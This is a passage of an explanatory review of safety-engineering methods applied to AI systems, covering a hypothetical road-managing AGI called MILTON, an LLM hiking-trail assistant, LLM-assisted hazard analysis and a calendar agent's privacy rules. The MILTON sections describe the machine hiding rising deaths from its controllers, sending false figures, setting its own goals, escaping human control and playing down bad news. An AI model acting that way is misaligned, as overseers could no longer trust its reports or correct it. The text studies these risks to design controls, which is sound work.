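- The social network contains 33 agents, meaning any person, organisation or machine that takes part. Among them are MILTON, its controllers, cyclists, the police, insurers, road infrastructure and smartphone apps.
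- The information network contains 41 pieces of information, such as road conditions, crash and injury data, complaints, and MILTON's own plans.

### What the networks show before anything breaks

Analysts describe how closely connected a network is by its density, the number of links it has divided by the number it could have. In a network of *n* nodes, each node could link to *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links if links in each direction count separately.

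| Network | Nodes | Possible links | Actual links | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Agents | 33 | 33 × 32 = 1,056 | 546 | 0.52 |
| Information | 41 | 41 × 40 = 1,640 | 433 | 0.26 |

(The paper gives 0.51 and 0.27 for the last two, a difference too small to matter.)

McLean and colleagues inferred from the high density of the task network that trouble in one task would quickly spread to the others. For example, poor monitoring of the roads would lead to poor operation. That may be right, but the density also depends on how the researchers drew the network. They linked two tasks if people would do them together or in sequence, if one depended on the other, or if one's outcome would influence the other. With only five very broad tasks and such a loose rule, almost any system would look tightly connected.

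The missing links seem more informative. There are five, which can be identified from the paper's examples and its counts of the links entering and leaving each task. Four of them would have connected managing the AGI to the two road tasks. Managing the AGI is also the only task under human monitoring. So on this map, the people in charge of MILTON learn nothing directly from running or monitoring the roads. Their information comes through MILTON's own operations and through public relations.

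This may be a simplification in the drawing. In the network of agents, the controllers receive information from nine of the other 32, so they might learn about the roads another way. Still, a designer who noticed the gap could write a useful constraint requiring the controllers to have at least one source of information about the roads that does not pass through MILTON. Breaking links would not have led to this constraint, because an analyst can only break links that are in the drawing.

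McLean and colleagues had a different worry about the social network, in which MILTON has no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians. It would have to influence them through apps, news media and social media, and might do so by spreading misinformation. If MILTON concluded that human drivers were the main obstacle to safe roads, it could campaign against them, lobby the government, or persuade insurers to charge them more. Here too, the researchers found the risk by examining the network's structure and considering how a capable machine might use it.

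### From a missing message to a constraint

The EAST-BL analysis begins by combining the networks. For each link between two tasks or two agents, the analysts list the pieces of information that have to pass along it. Then they remove each piece in turn and write down what could happen.

One of these links carries information, including road conditions, from MILTON to the drivers of partly automated cars. When the analysts remove the information about road conditions, drivers plan their trips without it and travel unsafely. McLean and colleagues identify only the risk, but it is easy to derive a constraint from it. If a road has flooded, drivers must know before they reach it. As with the ferry cars, a second constraint should cover failures of the first. If the warning has not reached the drivers, MILTON must detect this and stop traffic from entering the flooded stretch. An engineer could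 meet both constraints with a dashboard message, a roadside sign or a barrier.

The table traces four more broken links in the same way. The risks come from the study, and the constraints in the last column illustrate what a designer might write.

| Broken link | Missing information | Risk | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILTON to vehicle manufacturers | Crash and injury data | Manufacturers fail to improve the protection of people in cars | Manufacturers must receive the data on every injury crash that involves their vehicles |
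| Operating the roads to managing public relations | Financial data | The public does not trust MILTON | The public must be able to see what the system costs |
| Managing the AGI to operating the AGI | MILTON's objective functions, the goals it is meant to pursue | MILTON may choose goals of its own and leave human control | Without a confirmed set of goals, MILTON must change nothing and leave the signals on fixed timings |
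| MILTON to its controllers | MILTON's plans | The controllers do not know what it intends and cannot keep control of it | MILTON must not carry out a major plan until its controllers have received it and had time to stop it |

The last constraint needs the word "major" because a system that adjusts thousands of traffic lights cannot wait for a person to approve each change. Somebody would have to define which plans count as major. Closing a road or changing which vehicles have priority might qualify, but adding four seconds to a green light would not.

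The missing plans also raise the possibility of deliberate concealment. A flood warning to drivers usually goes missing because a sensor or a radio has failed, but McLean and colleagues note that MILTON might deliberately withhold information from its controllers, for example by hiding a rise in deaths so that nobody reduces its powers. In the analysis, both count as the same broken link, although they need different repairs. A backup radio helps when the first one fails, whereas controllers who are being misled by MILTON need figures from another source, such as hospitals and the police.

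MILTON could also send false figures. The information would still arrive on time, so an analyst who asks only what happens when information is missing could overlook the problem. The researchers chose to study information that does not arrive, and left out cyberattacks and the dangers of connecting MILTON to the internet. An analyst could fairly easily extend the question to ask what would happen if each piece of information were wrong, late or forged, but this would make an already long list several times longer.

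### What the 363 risks count

The analysis found 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. The researchers sorted them into categories, some matching MILTON's goals and others added as they worked.

| Category | From tasks | From agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
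| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation of MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to 488 because one risk can belong to several categories. For example, if MILTON lacks information about the status of its connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so the researchers counted this risk under both safety and efficiency.

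The table counts risks but does not rank them by danger. Safety has almost nine times as many entries as removal from human control, but nobody estimated how likely any of the risks are or how much harm each would do. A bus company that plans a slow route counts the same as a machine that no longer answers to its controllers. A designer with a limited budget would have to rank the risks before using the list, and the study offers little help with that. It identifies the best-connected tasks, agents and information, but a well-connected node is not necessarily dangerous. Personal phone apps have more links than anything else in the social network, while MILTON's controllers have fewer than most.

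The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the information. Their list has five safety-related entries (crashes, incidents, hazards, road conditions and road user behaviour) but only one each for environmental and financial data. Removing the safety information therefore gives more results than removing the environmental information, whatever the roads are like. If the team had split environmental data into exhaust fumes, noise, run-off and damage to wildlife, the environmental total would probably have been several times higher.

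A similar problem affects what McLean and colleagues call a core finding, that missing information would prevent MILTON from learning and improving. They marked each risk according to whether it would hold back MILTON, the road system or both. The marks add up to 362 of the 363 risks. Since practically every broken link interferes with learning, designers cannot use this finding to decide which links to protect first. It is a good general reason to build a machine that can detect incomplete data, and the researchers recommend designing AGI to cope with missing and unexpected information.

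The 73 public relations risks are the most distinctive result. According to the researchers, earlier studies of AGI had not identified them, and the team found them by asking what MILTON would do all day, which includes handling complaints and explaining why a road is closed. If this goes badly, people may stop accepting MILTON and the government may remove it. The study treats that outcome as a risk, but whether removal would be a loss depends on how well MILTON is running the roads. If they have become more dangerous, public anger is a safeguard. A machine that manages its own reputation also has a reason to play down bad news. A sensible constraint would therefore require that the public receive correct figures on deaths, delays and costs, not that trust stay high. It would also be wise to have somebody else publish those figures.

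### Controls on developers, the machine and its surroundings

The drone and road studies both end with a call for controls. Salmon and colleagues divide these into controls on the people who develop an AGI, controls inside the AGI, and controls in the wider sociotechnical system. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, an undated University of the Sunshine Coast project page, gives examples of the last two. Controls inside the AGI could include common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules. Controls in the wider system could include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and suitable infrastructure. For developers, the page states only the aim of ensuring that they create safe systems.

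The division is useful because it discourages designers from putting all their effort into the machine. To reduce the risk that MILTON pursues goals of its own, for example, the government could refuse to accept the system until its developer has shown, in a simulated state, that MILTON stops when it has no confirmed goals. A decision rule inside MILTON could forbid it to edit those goals. Outside it, engineers could keep the old fixed signal timings ready and give the controllers a switch that MILTON cannot reach. The switch matters most if the internal rule fails. That rule relies on the machine whose behaviour is in doubt, and an AGI that can rewrite itself might rewrite the rule.

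But the three groups show where a control belongs, and a designer also needs to know what it must achieve. "Common sense" and "morals" are nowhere near specific enough for an engineer to test. "Monitoring" is better, but it leaves open who monitors what and how quickly they have to react. The missing step is to write a constraint, for example that the controllers must be able to return all signals to fixed timings within a minute. The designer can then ask which combination of developer, machine and surroundings could guarantee it, and test the answer.

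The project page describes a three-year programme, funded by the Australian Research Council, to design and test controls in each group and write guidelines for using them. This would supply much of what the two studies lack. *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (2023), a collection of views from human factors researchers, also calls for collaboration with AGI developers, who know things about their systems that an outside team has to imagine. In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon wrote that by early 2025 there had been little work on the interactions between AI and the people and organisations around it, and that all of these interactions need safety controls.

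### Experts examining their own invention

The two studies show that the methods can be applied to a system that exists only as a description. It is much harder to tell whether the results are right. The same eight researchers wrote the drone papers and the road study. They decided what MILTON was, drew its networks, broke the links and judged the consequences. If none of them thought of some way MILTON would deal with ambulances, for example, they were unlikely to discover it in a later step.

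McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. They reply that the team includes developers of EAST and has long experience of road safety research, and that no outside experts were available because nobody was building an AGI to manage roads. The last point is only partly convincing, because although there were no experts on MILTON itself, many people knew its surroundings well. A traffic controller or an ambulance dispatcher could have said which agents were missing from the list of 33, and a police officer could have said which messages tend to arrive late.

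One researcher, McLean, first analysed the broken links. Salmon reviewed the analysis, the two resolved their disagreements by discussion, and the other researchers then commented. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how much the list depends on who writes it, because reviewers who see a finished list tend to correct its entries and may not notice what is missing. Two analysts working separately would have shown this better.

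It is also unclear which links the researchers broke. They say that the social network covers only exchanges between MILTON and the other agents, which would allow at most 64 links, but they report 546. They probably drew the whole network and then broke only MILTON's own links. They list the missing interactions between other agents as a limitation, and it is a significant one for roads, where a cyclist and a self-driving car can collide without MILTON sending or receiving anything.

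The choice of method probably influenced the kinds of risk that the team found. Analysts using EAST-BL consider what happens when information fails to arrive, and most of the results for MILTON are about people or machines that lack information. Only 21 of the 363 risks concern removal from human control, and even these begin with something that was not passed on, such as goals, plans or explanations. But a machine can receive its goals correctly and still pursue them in a harmful way. For example, McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might eventually recommend abolishing the road system because it kills people, costs money and pollutes. They arrive at this case by reasoning about an intelligent machine with the goal of reducing these problems, and it involves no broken link.

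WDA-BN is better suited to identifying harmful goals because it maps the system's purposes and values and requires the analyst to consider what happens when the system neglects one of them. This may be partly why harmful goals stand out in the drone papers and missing information stands out in the road study. The two systems also differ in other ways, so these cases alone can't show whether the choice of method explains the contrast. The methods' different strengths are a reason for designers to use both, as the team did in the 2024 drone study.

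The gravest risks, escape from human control and unsafe goals, were already among the six groups in the 2021 review, and anybody who had read the literature would have listed them. The methods added detail about where in the system these risks could arise, for example on the link that carries MILTON's plans to its controllers, which is more useful to an engineer than a general warning. They also identified public relations risks, which the existing literature had missed. Neither study compared its results with those of a group that worked without the method, so some of the results may have come simply from eight experienced people spending days thinking about one machine. A second team could still make the comparison with little effort by taking the published description of MILTON, listing the risks without drawing any networks, and checking how many of the 363 it found and how many new ones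 it added.

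## A trail-recommendation assistant analysed with STPA

Listing MILTON's risks took eight researchers several days of meetings. A small software company can rarely spare that much effort for one product and often has nobody trained in safety engineering. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried to make the work manageable for such a company by giving the most laborious parts to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They used a slightly modified form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

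Their example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails, inspired by a real one called AllTrails that runs inside ChatGPT. A user might ask for dog-friendly trails near a town, and the assistant looks up trail data and writes a reply. As far as the researchers know, its only controls are its developers' written instructions and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards. They chose it because it seems harmless, and they assumed that its developers would extend it and that many people would use it.

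### Step 1: from stakeholders to constraints

The analyst begins by listing everyone with a stake in the system and what each of them values, then turns each value into a loss. Hikers value accurate information, for example, so inaccurate information is a loss. Hong and colleagues included people whom the assistant affects only indirectly. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 20 stakeholders, including hikers, the app's developers, the organisations that look after trails, and local businesses. These stakeholders had 145 losses between them.

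The analyst then looks for hazards that could lead to each loss. GPT-4o went through all 145 losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and produced 1,159 hazards. Many overlapped, so the researchers had the model reduce the list to 50 by merging similar hazards, while they supervised how fine the distinctions should be.

One of the 50 reads: "System recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions." The researchers say they would not have anticipated it without a systematic analysis. A park ranger would probably have thought of it at once, so GPT-4o may have helped here mainly by supplying knowledge the team lacked.

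The danger to hikers is a good hazard to follow through the remaining steps. Hong and colleagues did not analyse it further, so everything in the example below except the hazard itself is illustrative.

The loss is a hiker's injury or death. The analyst should replace the word "hazardous" in the hazard before inverting it. Leveson and Thomas warn against words like "unsafe" in a hazard because they don't specify which states are dangerous. A more exact version is that the assistant recommends a trail that is closed, that is under an official flood, fire or storm warning, or that the hiker cannot finish before dark. Inverting this gives the constraint that every trail the assistant recommends must be open, free of such warnings and short enough for the hiker to finish before dark. To handle failure, a further constraint requires that if a recommended trail becomes dangerous, the hiker must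 find out before setting off.

### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Controllers with more authority appear higher, so commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller chooses its commands using a process model, its representation of the current state of whatever it controls. For a person this is a mental model, and for a program it may be a few stored values.

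A diagram of the existing assistant would be small, with the developers giving instructions to the language model, the model sending recommendations to the hiker, and the hiker replying in the chat. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram can itself expose a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. The developers could instruct the model to avoid flooded trails, but the model cannot identify those trails unless the trail data include current closures.

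Because the assistant had so few controllers, Hong and colleagues used this step to design new ones. They looked for controllers that would prevent a hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the loss. They used GPT-4o to help find 10 to 15 possible designs per hazard. For the hiker, a program could remove closed trails from the results, or the assistant could ask for the date of the hike. The assistant could also show the ranger's phone number beside each trail, or remind the hiker to give a friend the route.

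The researchers designed controllers for only three of the 50 hazards: poorly personalised recommendations, no central dashboard for monitoring performance and feedback, and no way for users to withdraw consent or see their data. People weighed the risks and costs of GPT-4o's suggestions, then adopted, changed or combined some of them. The resulting control structure includes user feedback and several levels of monitoring.

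Somebody has to make these judgements because the suggestions can conflict. One was to let users connect their social media or fitness accounts so that the assistant could personalise its recommendations. This would also give the assistant more personal data, which would make the lack of a way to withdraw consent more serious.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A controller that designers add for safety can itself cause harm. The analyst therefore checks each command in the control structure for four ways it could lead to a hazard. Suppose the developers add a conditions check, a program that compares each trail with official closures and warnings and can withhold the trail from the hiker.

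| How the command can be unsafe | Illustration: the command to withhold a trail |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The check lets through a trail that is closed because of a flood |
| It causes a hazard when given | The check withholds the only marked trail, so the hiker sets out on an unmarked one |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The check withholds the trail after the hiker has read the recommendation and left home |
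| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The check releases the trail when the storm warning ends, although the path is still under water |

Hong and colleagues applied a similar checklist to one command in their own control structure that lets data scientists switch the assistant to another version of the language model or change its prompts. If they upgrade too early, without proper testing, the assistant may become unreliable. If they wait too long, users keep getting poor recommendations.

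### Step 4: loss scenarios

Finally, the analyst identifies what could cause each unsafe control action and how a sound command could fail to take effect. These are called loss scenarios, and many involve a process model that doesn't match reality.

Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not respond. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers would work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

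The conditions check could fail for equally ordinary reasons:

- A flood warning names a river valley, the trail data give only the trail's name, and the check finds no match.
- The warning service is offline, and the check treats the lack of a reply as the lack of a warning.
- A hiker asks on Thursday about a walk on Saturday, and the check uses Thursday's weather.
- The check withholds the trail, but the language model mentions it anyway because the trail appeared in its training data.

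Each scenario leads to a more specific constraint. For example, the assistant must not recommend a trail when the check has received no reply about it, and no trail name may reach the hiker without passing the check for the day of the hike. A programmer could enforce the second constraint in software. The analyst then adds any new controllers to the diagram and examines them in the same way.

In their example, Hong and colleagues suggest that data scientists might upgrade too early because they trust the improvements in a new model and don't check how it works with the trail database. They might act too late because they have too much data or poor tools. Thinking about failures like these also showed the researchers that their monitoring plan was naive, because nothing in it ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard, notice a problem, and keep looking after a run of false alarms.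 They concluded that the developers should set up automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false alarms, and a monthly check-in between the operator and a named person.

The dashboard problem probably began in step 1, with the wording of the hazard. "Lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, and a dashboard that nobody reads would satisfy its inverse. Following Leveson and Thomas, an analyst would describe the state to avoid, for instance that the recommendations get worse and nobody who could correct them knows. The inverse of that hazard requires someone who could correct the recommendations to find out when they get worse, so the analyst would have asked much earlier who reads the dashboard.

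### What a list of fifty hazards can miss

GPT-4o and the researchers divided the work roughly as follows.

| Part of the analysis | What GPT-4o did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders and losses | Suggested them from a description of the app | Wrote prompts that encouraged it to include indirect stakeholders |
| Hazards | Listed 1,159 and helped to merge them | Supervised the merging into 50 |
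| Choice of hazards for controller design | Nothing | Chose three |
| Controllers | Suggested designs | Judged, changed and combined the designs, and drew the control structure |
| Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios | Helped to work through the checklist | Chose the command to examine and revised the monitoring |

The count of 1,159 hazards, like MILTON's 363 risks, mostly reflects the procedure rather than how thorough the analysis was. The researchers looked for hazards one loss at a time and found about eight for each. Twice as many losses would probably have produced about twice as many hazards, whether or not any of them were new. The researchers later merged entries, which shortened the list by 96%.

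Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, gives a formula that makes the difficulty plain. It defines the quality of an analysis as

Q = |S_identified| / |S|

where S is the set of all safety-critical issues, S_identified is the set that the analysis finds, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Before the system is in use, an analyst can count the issues on the list, but nobody knows how many exist. Fifty hazards could be nearly all of them or a third of them. A longer list raises Q only if the extra entries are real issues that the list did not already contain.

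A gap in the list of stakeholders, like a gap in the system description, persists to the end of the analysis. If the list leaves out mountain rescue teams, nobody will ask GPT-4o how the assistant could send hikers to places where a rescue is especially dangerous.

Merging hazards can hide differences that matter to a designer. The trail hazard combines damage to sensitive areas with danger to hikers. A fixed map of protected areas might be enough to prevent the damage, but keeping hikers safe requires current information about weather and closures. A developer who adds only the map could mark the whole hazard as solved while hikers are still in danger.

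Leveson and Thomas also recommend a short list, usually of no more than seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long one. They start with a few broad hazards and divide them later if necessary. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, they ask what must be controlled to prevent this, and derive more specific hazards for braking, acceleration and steering. Similarly, a trail beyond the hiker's safe limits could be divided into problems with weather, closures, daylight and difficulty. A reviewer who sees only those four headings has a fair chance of noticing that drinking water is missing.

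Hong and colleagues chose three hazards and left out 47, including the one most likely to kill somebody. This did no harm, because they wanted to demonstrate a method. A company that made the same choice would have better personalisation and a proper consent form, but its assistant might still send hikers to flooded trails. To avoid this, a team can rank the losses before looking for hazards, as Leveson and Thomas suggest for setting priorities. Each hazard traces back to one or more losses, so the team can start with the hazards that lead to the worst losses.

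*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* is a position paper and reports no check of the hazards by independent safety experts, so it does not show how many of the 50 are sound or what a safety engineer would have added. It does show that a language model can produce many candidate hazards with little effort, and that some of them surprise developers. The researchers warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis.

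### How accurate language models are as analysts

In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024), the handbook's co-author, describes an early trial in which he gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, although the handbook tells analysts not to. After 22 prompts and about two hours, it had produced two hazards. Thomas estimates that after 20 to 30 minutes of study, a person learning STPA could do the same part in 10 to 20 minutes.

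He used simple prompts, and models have improved greatly since, so the two hours are weak evidence of what a current model would need. His other concern still matters, because most of the wrong answers would have looked reasonable to somebody who did not know STPA well, and the developers whom Hong and colleagues want to help do not know it well.

Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Neither model treated the system as a whole or followed up on its earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a particular problem in STPA because each step uses the results of the one before.

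Models may do better when people complete the first two steps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) leaves the losses, hazards and control structure to engineers and uses GPT-4o for the later steps, where the number of items grows fastest. A system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per command, and 320 loss scenarios if each unsafe control action has four kinds of cause.

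Their framework, a Python library, also keeps the items connected. It requires programmers to link each hazard to its losses and each unsafe control action to its hazards. They can also link a piece of software to the safety responsibility it carries, and make the program stop with an error if that link is missing. A developer who wanted to delete the hiking assistant's conditions check could then see that it protects hikers from injury.

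Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system. They gave it the control structure as an image, along with the losses, the hazards and a few sample answers. People familiar with STPA then rated its output.

| What GPT-4o wrote | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

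The score for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks, because 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from several unrelated handbook examples that the researchers had given GPT-4o. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although a scenario about a satellite does not help an engineer design aircraft brakes. A scenario in STPA does not have to involve a command in the diagram, as the researchers argue, but it should concern the system under study.

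They also asked GPT-4o which losses each hazard could lead to, using 75 pairs from five handbook examples. It found every link the handbook lists and proposed others. In the radiation therapy example, half of its proposed links were not in the handbook, but at least one of these, between unnecessary exposure of a non-patient and physical injury, seems right.

The ratings measure how many of the model's answers were acceptable, but not what it missed. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included the handbook. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, raises the same problem with public examples and calls for tests against reference analyses by experts.

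Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *SAFARI*, for a related method that the car industry uses. They collected 3,000 assessments from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. Two safety engineers reviewed each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to describe the hazard in each test case and rate its severity, how often the situation occurs, and how well people could control it. A standard table converts these three ratings into a safety class.

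The models were generally good at naming the people at risk. They were much worse at explaining how the situation would lead to harm, where the best score was 0.2 out of 1. Another language model gave these scores, but its ratings agreed closely with engineers' ratings in a sample of 180 answers. For the safety class, the best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally.

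Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the classification worse. They wrongly put 14.9% of the cases that needed a safety class into the category that needs no special safety measures when they didn't write out their reasoning, and 41.0% when they did. Choosing three hazards out of 50 for the hiking assistant also requires judging how serious each one is, so a team could reasonably let a model suggest hazards but leave that choice to people.

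### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

A person who supervises a language model during an STPA is also a controller, who gives instructions and corrections and decides whether to accept the results. Thomas sketched an analysis of this arrangement in 2024, in which one unsafe control action is accepting an incorrect result. The supervisor might do this because the results arrive so quickly that he or she looks only for familiar mistakes, or because he or she believes ChatGPT's claim that it has already corrected them.

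Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, turned the idea into a working tool. A language model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates four blanks for every command, one for each way in which it could be unsafe, and the model must fill each blank or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip, for example, what happens if a command comes too late. But if the model leaves a command out of the control structure, the software creates no blanks for it.

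The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself, counting the language model, the software checks and the engineer on duty among its controllers. One hazard is that the tool emails a report that still contains errors, so it must block the email until somebody corrects them or the engineer records a reason for overriding the block. Another is that somebody tampers with a system's description to steer the analysis, so the tool must treat every description as untrusted. Of the 29 principles in the full set, 21 govern how the model writes an analysis and eight govern the rest of the tool.

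To check whether the principles follow from the tool's design, Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse a description of the tool and searched the results for words that matched each principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight of the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered 12 of the writing principles and three of the others. The researchers conclude that a weak result reflects the model and not the principles.

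The test is weaker than those figures suggest because the models had the principles in their instructions and could repeat them. Repetition doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the GPT-4o pair mentioned six of the eight machinery principles without any principles in its instructions, more than it did with all 29. The researchers report this, along with an earlier, more favourable result that they could not reproduce. Word matching also favours long answers, so the counts are a poor measure of an analysis's quality.

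Another experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke bad work, such as invented citations or missing types of unsafe control action. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 writing principles. The specific instructions helped the model avoid known mistakes, but the experiment did not measure whether they helped it find more hazards.

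The choice of model also greatly affected the length of the analysis. On three conventional systems (a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. A team that used only GPT-4o might have thought 45 was thorough. Nobody knows how many of the other 138 are useful, because no safety engineers have independently scored the analyses. Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important check still missing.

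### Whether people or the model should start

Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI's analysis instead of writing their own tend to think within its categories, and that they doubt their own findings when the AI has not made them too. Siddique estimates that they spend 60 to 70% of their time checking the AI's entries, but has not measured this. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole job.

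*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own procedure. One language model wrote loss scenarios, and a separate model instance grouped them. The paper advises readers to treat the groups as candidates, because the models may have skewed which scenarios came up.

Siddique recommends that people do their own analysis before they see the AI's. They can then ask the AI to find gaps in their list, or an engineer can combine lists that people and the AI made separately. The argument is based on a mathematical model and earlier research into how people use automation, so it still needs a direct test with safety engineers.

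Hong and colleagues mostly had GPT-4o suggest items and then had people select from them. A company could reverse this order by asking two developers and a park ranger to spend an afternoon listing hazards before anybody uses the model. Any sound entries that the model then failed to produce would give the company a rough idea of what the model tends to miss. The afternoon would use up some of the time that the model saves, but that is worthwhile for an assistant that could send somebody onto a flooded trail.

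## A calendar agent and the enforcement of a constraint

The hiking assistant could only give its user bad advice, but an AI agent with an email account can do harm before its user sees anything. A constraint written in a design document is therefore of little use unless something stops the email that would violate it. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) work through this enforcement step for a calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They start from STPA and end with rules that a computer can enforce.

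The agent's job is to resolve scheduling conflicts whenever its user edits the calendar. It is a language model with three tools:

- `list_events` returns every event with its details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

In the example, the user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to one the next day. The agent notices a clash with a work meeting with Bob and offers to move the meeting to three o'clock. When the user agrees, the agent moves the meeting and sends a notification that reveals the appointment to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked the agent and every tool has worked as intended.

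A developer could have a second language model read each outgoing email and stop the sensitive ones. Doshi and colleagues point out that somebody would first have to foresee the problem, and that the second model might still miss a sensitive title or block harmless emails. They wanted a rule that makes the leak impossible rather than less likely.

### From people's values to rules

As in the hiking study, the analysis starts with stakeholders and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value timely communication, so hearing late about a change is also a loss. The researchers derived two requirements from these losses.

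The notification requirement is that the agent promptly tells all other attendees whenever it updates an event. The privacy requirement limits these emails to the event's essential details (time, location, title and description). They must not include private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.

A developer who thought only about the leak might have required only privacy. An agent that never sends email would meet that requirement but leave Bob sitting in a meeting room at noon.

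A computer can't check either requirement as it stands, because nobody has defined "private" or "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrote them as specifications:

- **Privacy:** All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. The user can confirm privacy labels, and every email must leave out data that is private to its recipient.
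- **Notification:** One email to every attendee must directly follow each call to `update_event`.

Software can enforce the privacy specification by looking up whether Bob is attending the appointment, without determining whether a disease is embarrassing. The specification therefore gives a dental check-up the same protection as an appointment about an embarrassing disease.

The specification misses some disclosures that the requirement forbids. Suppose the user types, "Move my meeting with Bob, I have a hangover." The requirement forbids passing on this personal reason, but the specification covers only the details of events, and the hangover isn't one. A developer could close the gap by treating everything the user types as private until the user confirms otherwise. This gap is fairly easy to find because the requirement and the specification are both written down and somebody can compare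 them.

Automating the translation would not remove the difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in making agents verifiably safe. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. A wrong translation can be worse than none, because the computer will reliably enforce the wrong rule while people think the problem is solved.

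### Where information may flow

The privacy specification is an example of information flow control, a technique from the 1970s. A program attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to anything computed from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a version for agents in which software checks the labels before each tool call.

For the calendar, a label can simply be the set of people who may read the data. Write R(x) for the permitted readers of x. If x is a detail of event e, then

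R(x) = {user} ∪ attendees(e)

If the agent produces y from x₁, …, xₙ, nobody may read y who could not read all of its ingredients:

R(y) ⊆ R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

The rule for email is then that the agent may call `send_email` with recipient p and message m only if p ∈ R(m).

Only the user may read the title of the medical appointment, while both the user and Bob may read the title of their meeting. An email that uses both titles may go only to people allowed to read both, so it cannot go to Bob. The flow-control system for agents in *APPA* (2026) combines sets of readers in the same way. *SPA* (2026) similarly rejects a tool call with several arguments if any one of them is insufficiently trusted.

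The language model complicates enforcement. `list_events` adds the whole calendar to the text the model reads, and anything the model writes afterwards might draw on any of it. A cautious program must then give every email the strictest label, which would usually leave the user as the only permitted recipient. Doshi and colleagues suggest masking unrelated events before the agent writes an email. The model might then see that noon to one is taken, but not why.

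Even the new time reveals a little about the appointment. The agent proposed three o'clock because of the appointment, so under a strict reading the time inherits the appointment's label and the agent cannot share it with Bob. The user's agreement to the new time can lift this restriction if the software records it as permission to share. Bob still learns that something came up at noon, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, because the only way to prevent it is to leave the meeting at noon.

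### In what order the agent may act

The notification specification is a temporal constraint, which limits the order of actions. Engineers often write such constraints in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. If Bob is the only other attendee of event e, the specification becomes

G( update_event(e) → X send_email(Bob, e) )

Whenever the agent updates the event, its next call must be an email to Bob about it. If there are n other attendees, the next n calls must be emails, one to each of them in any order.

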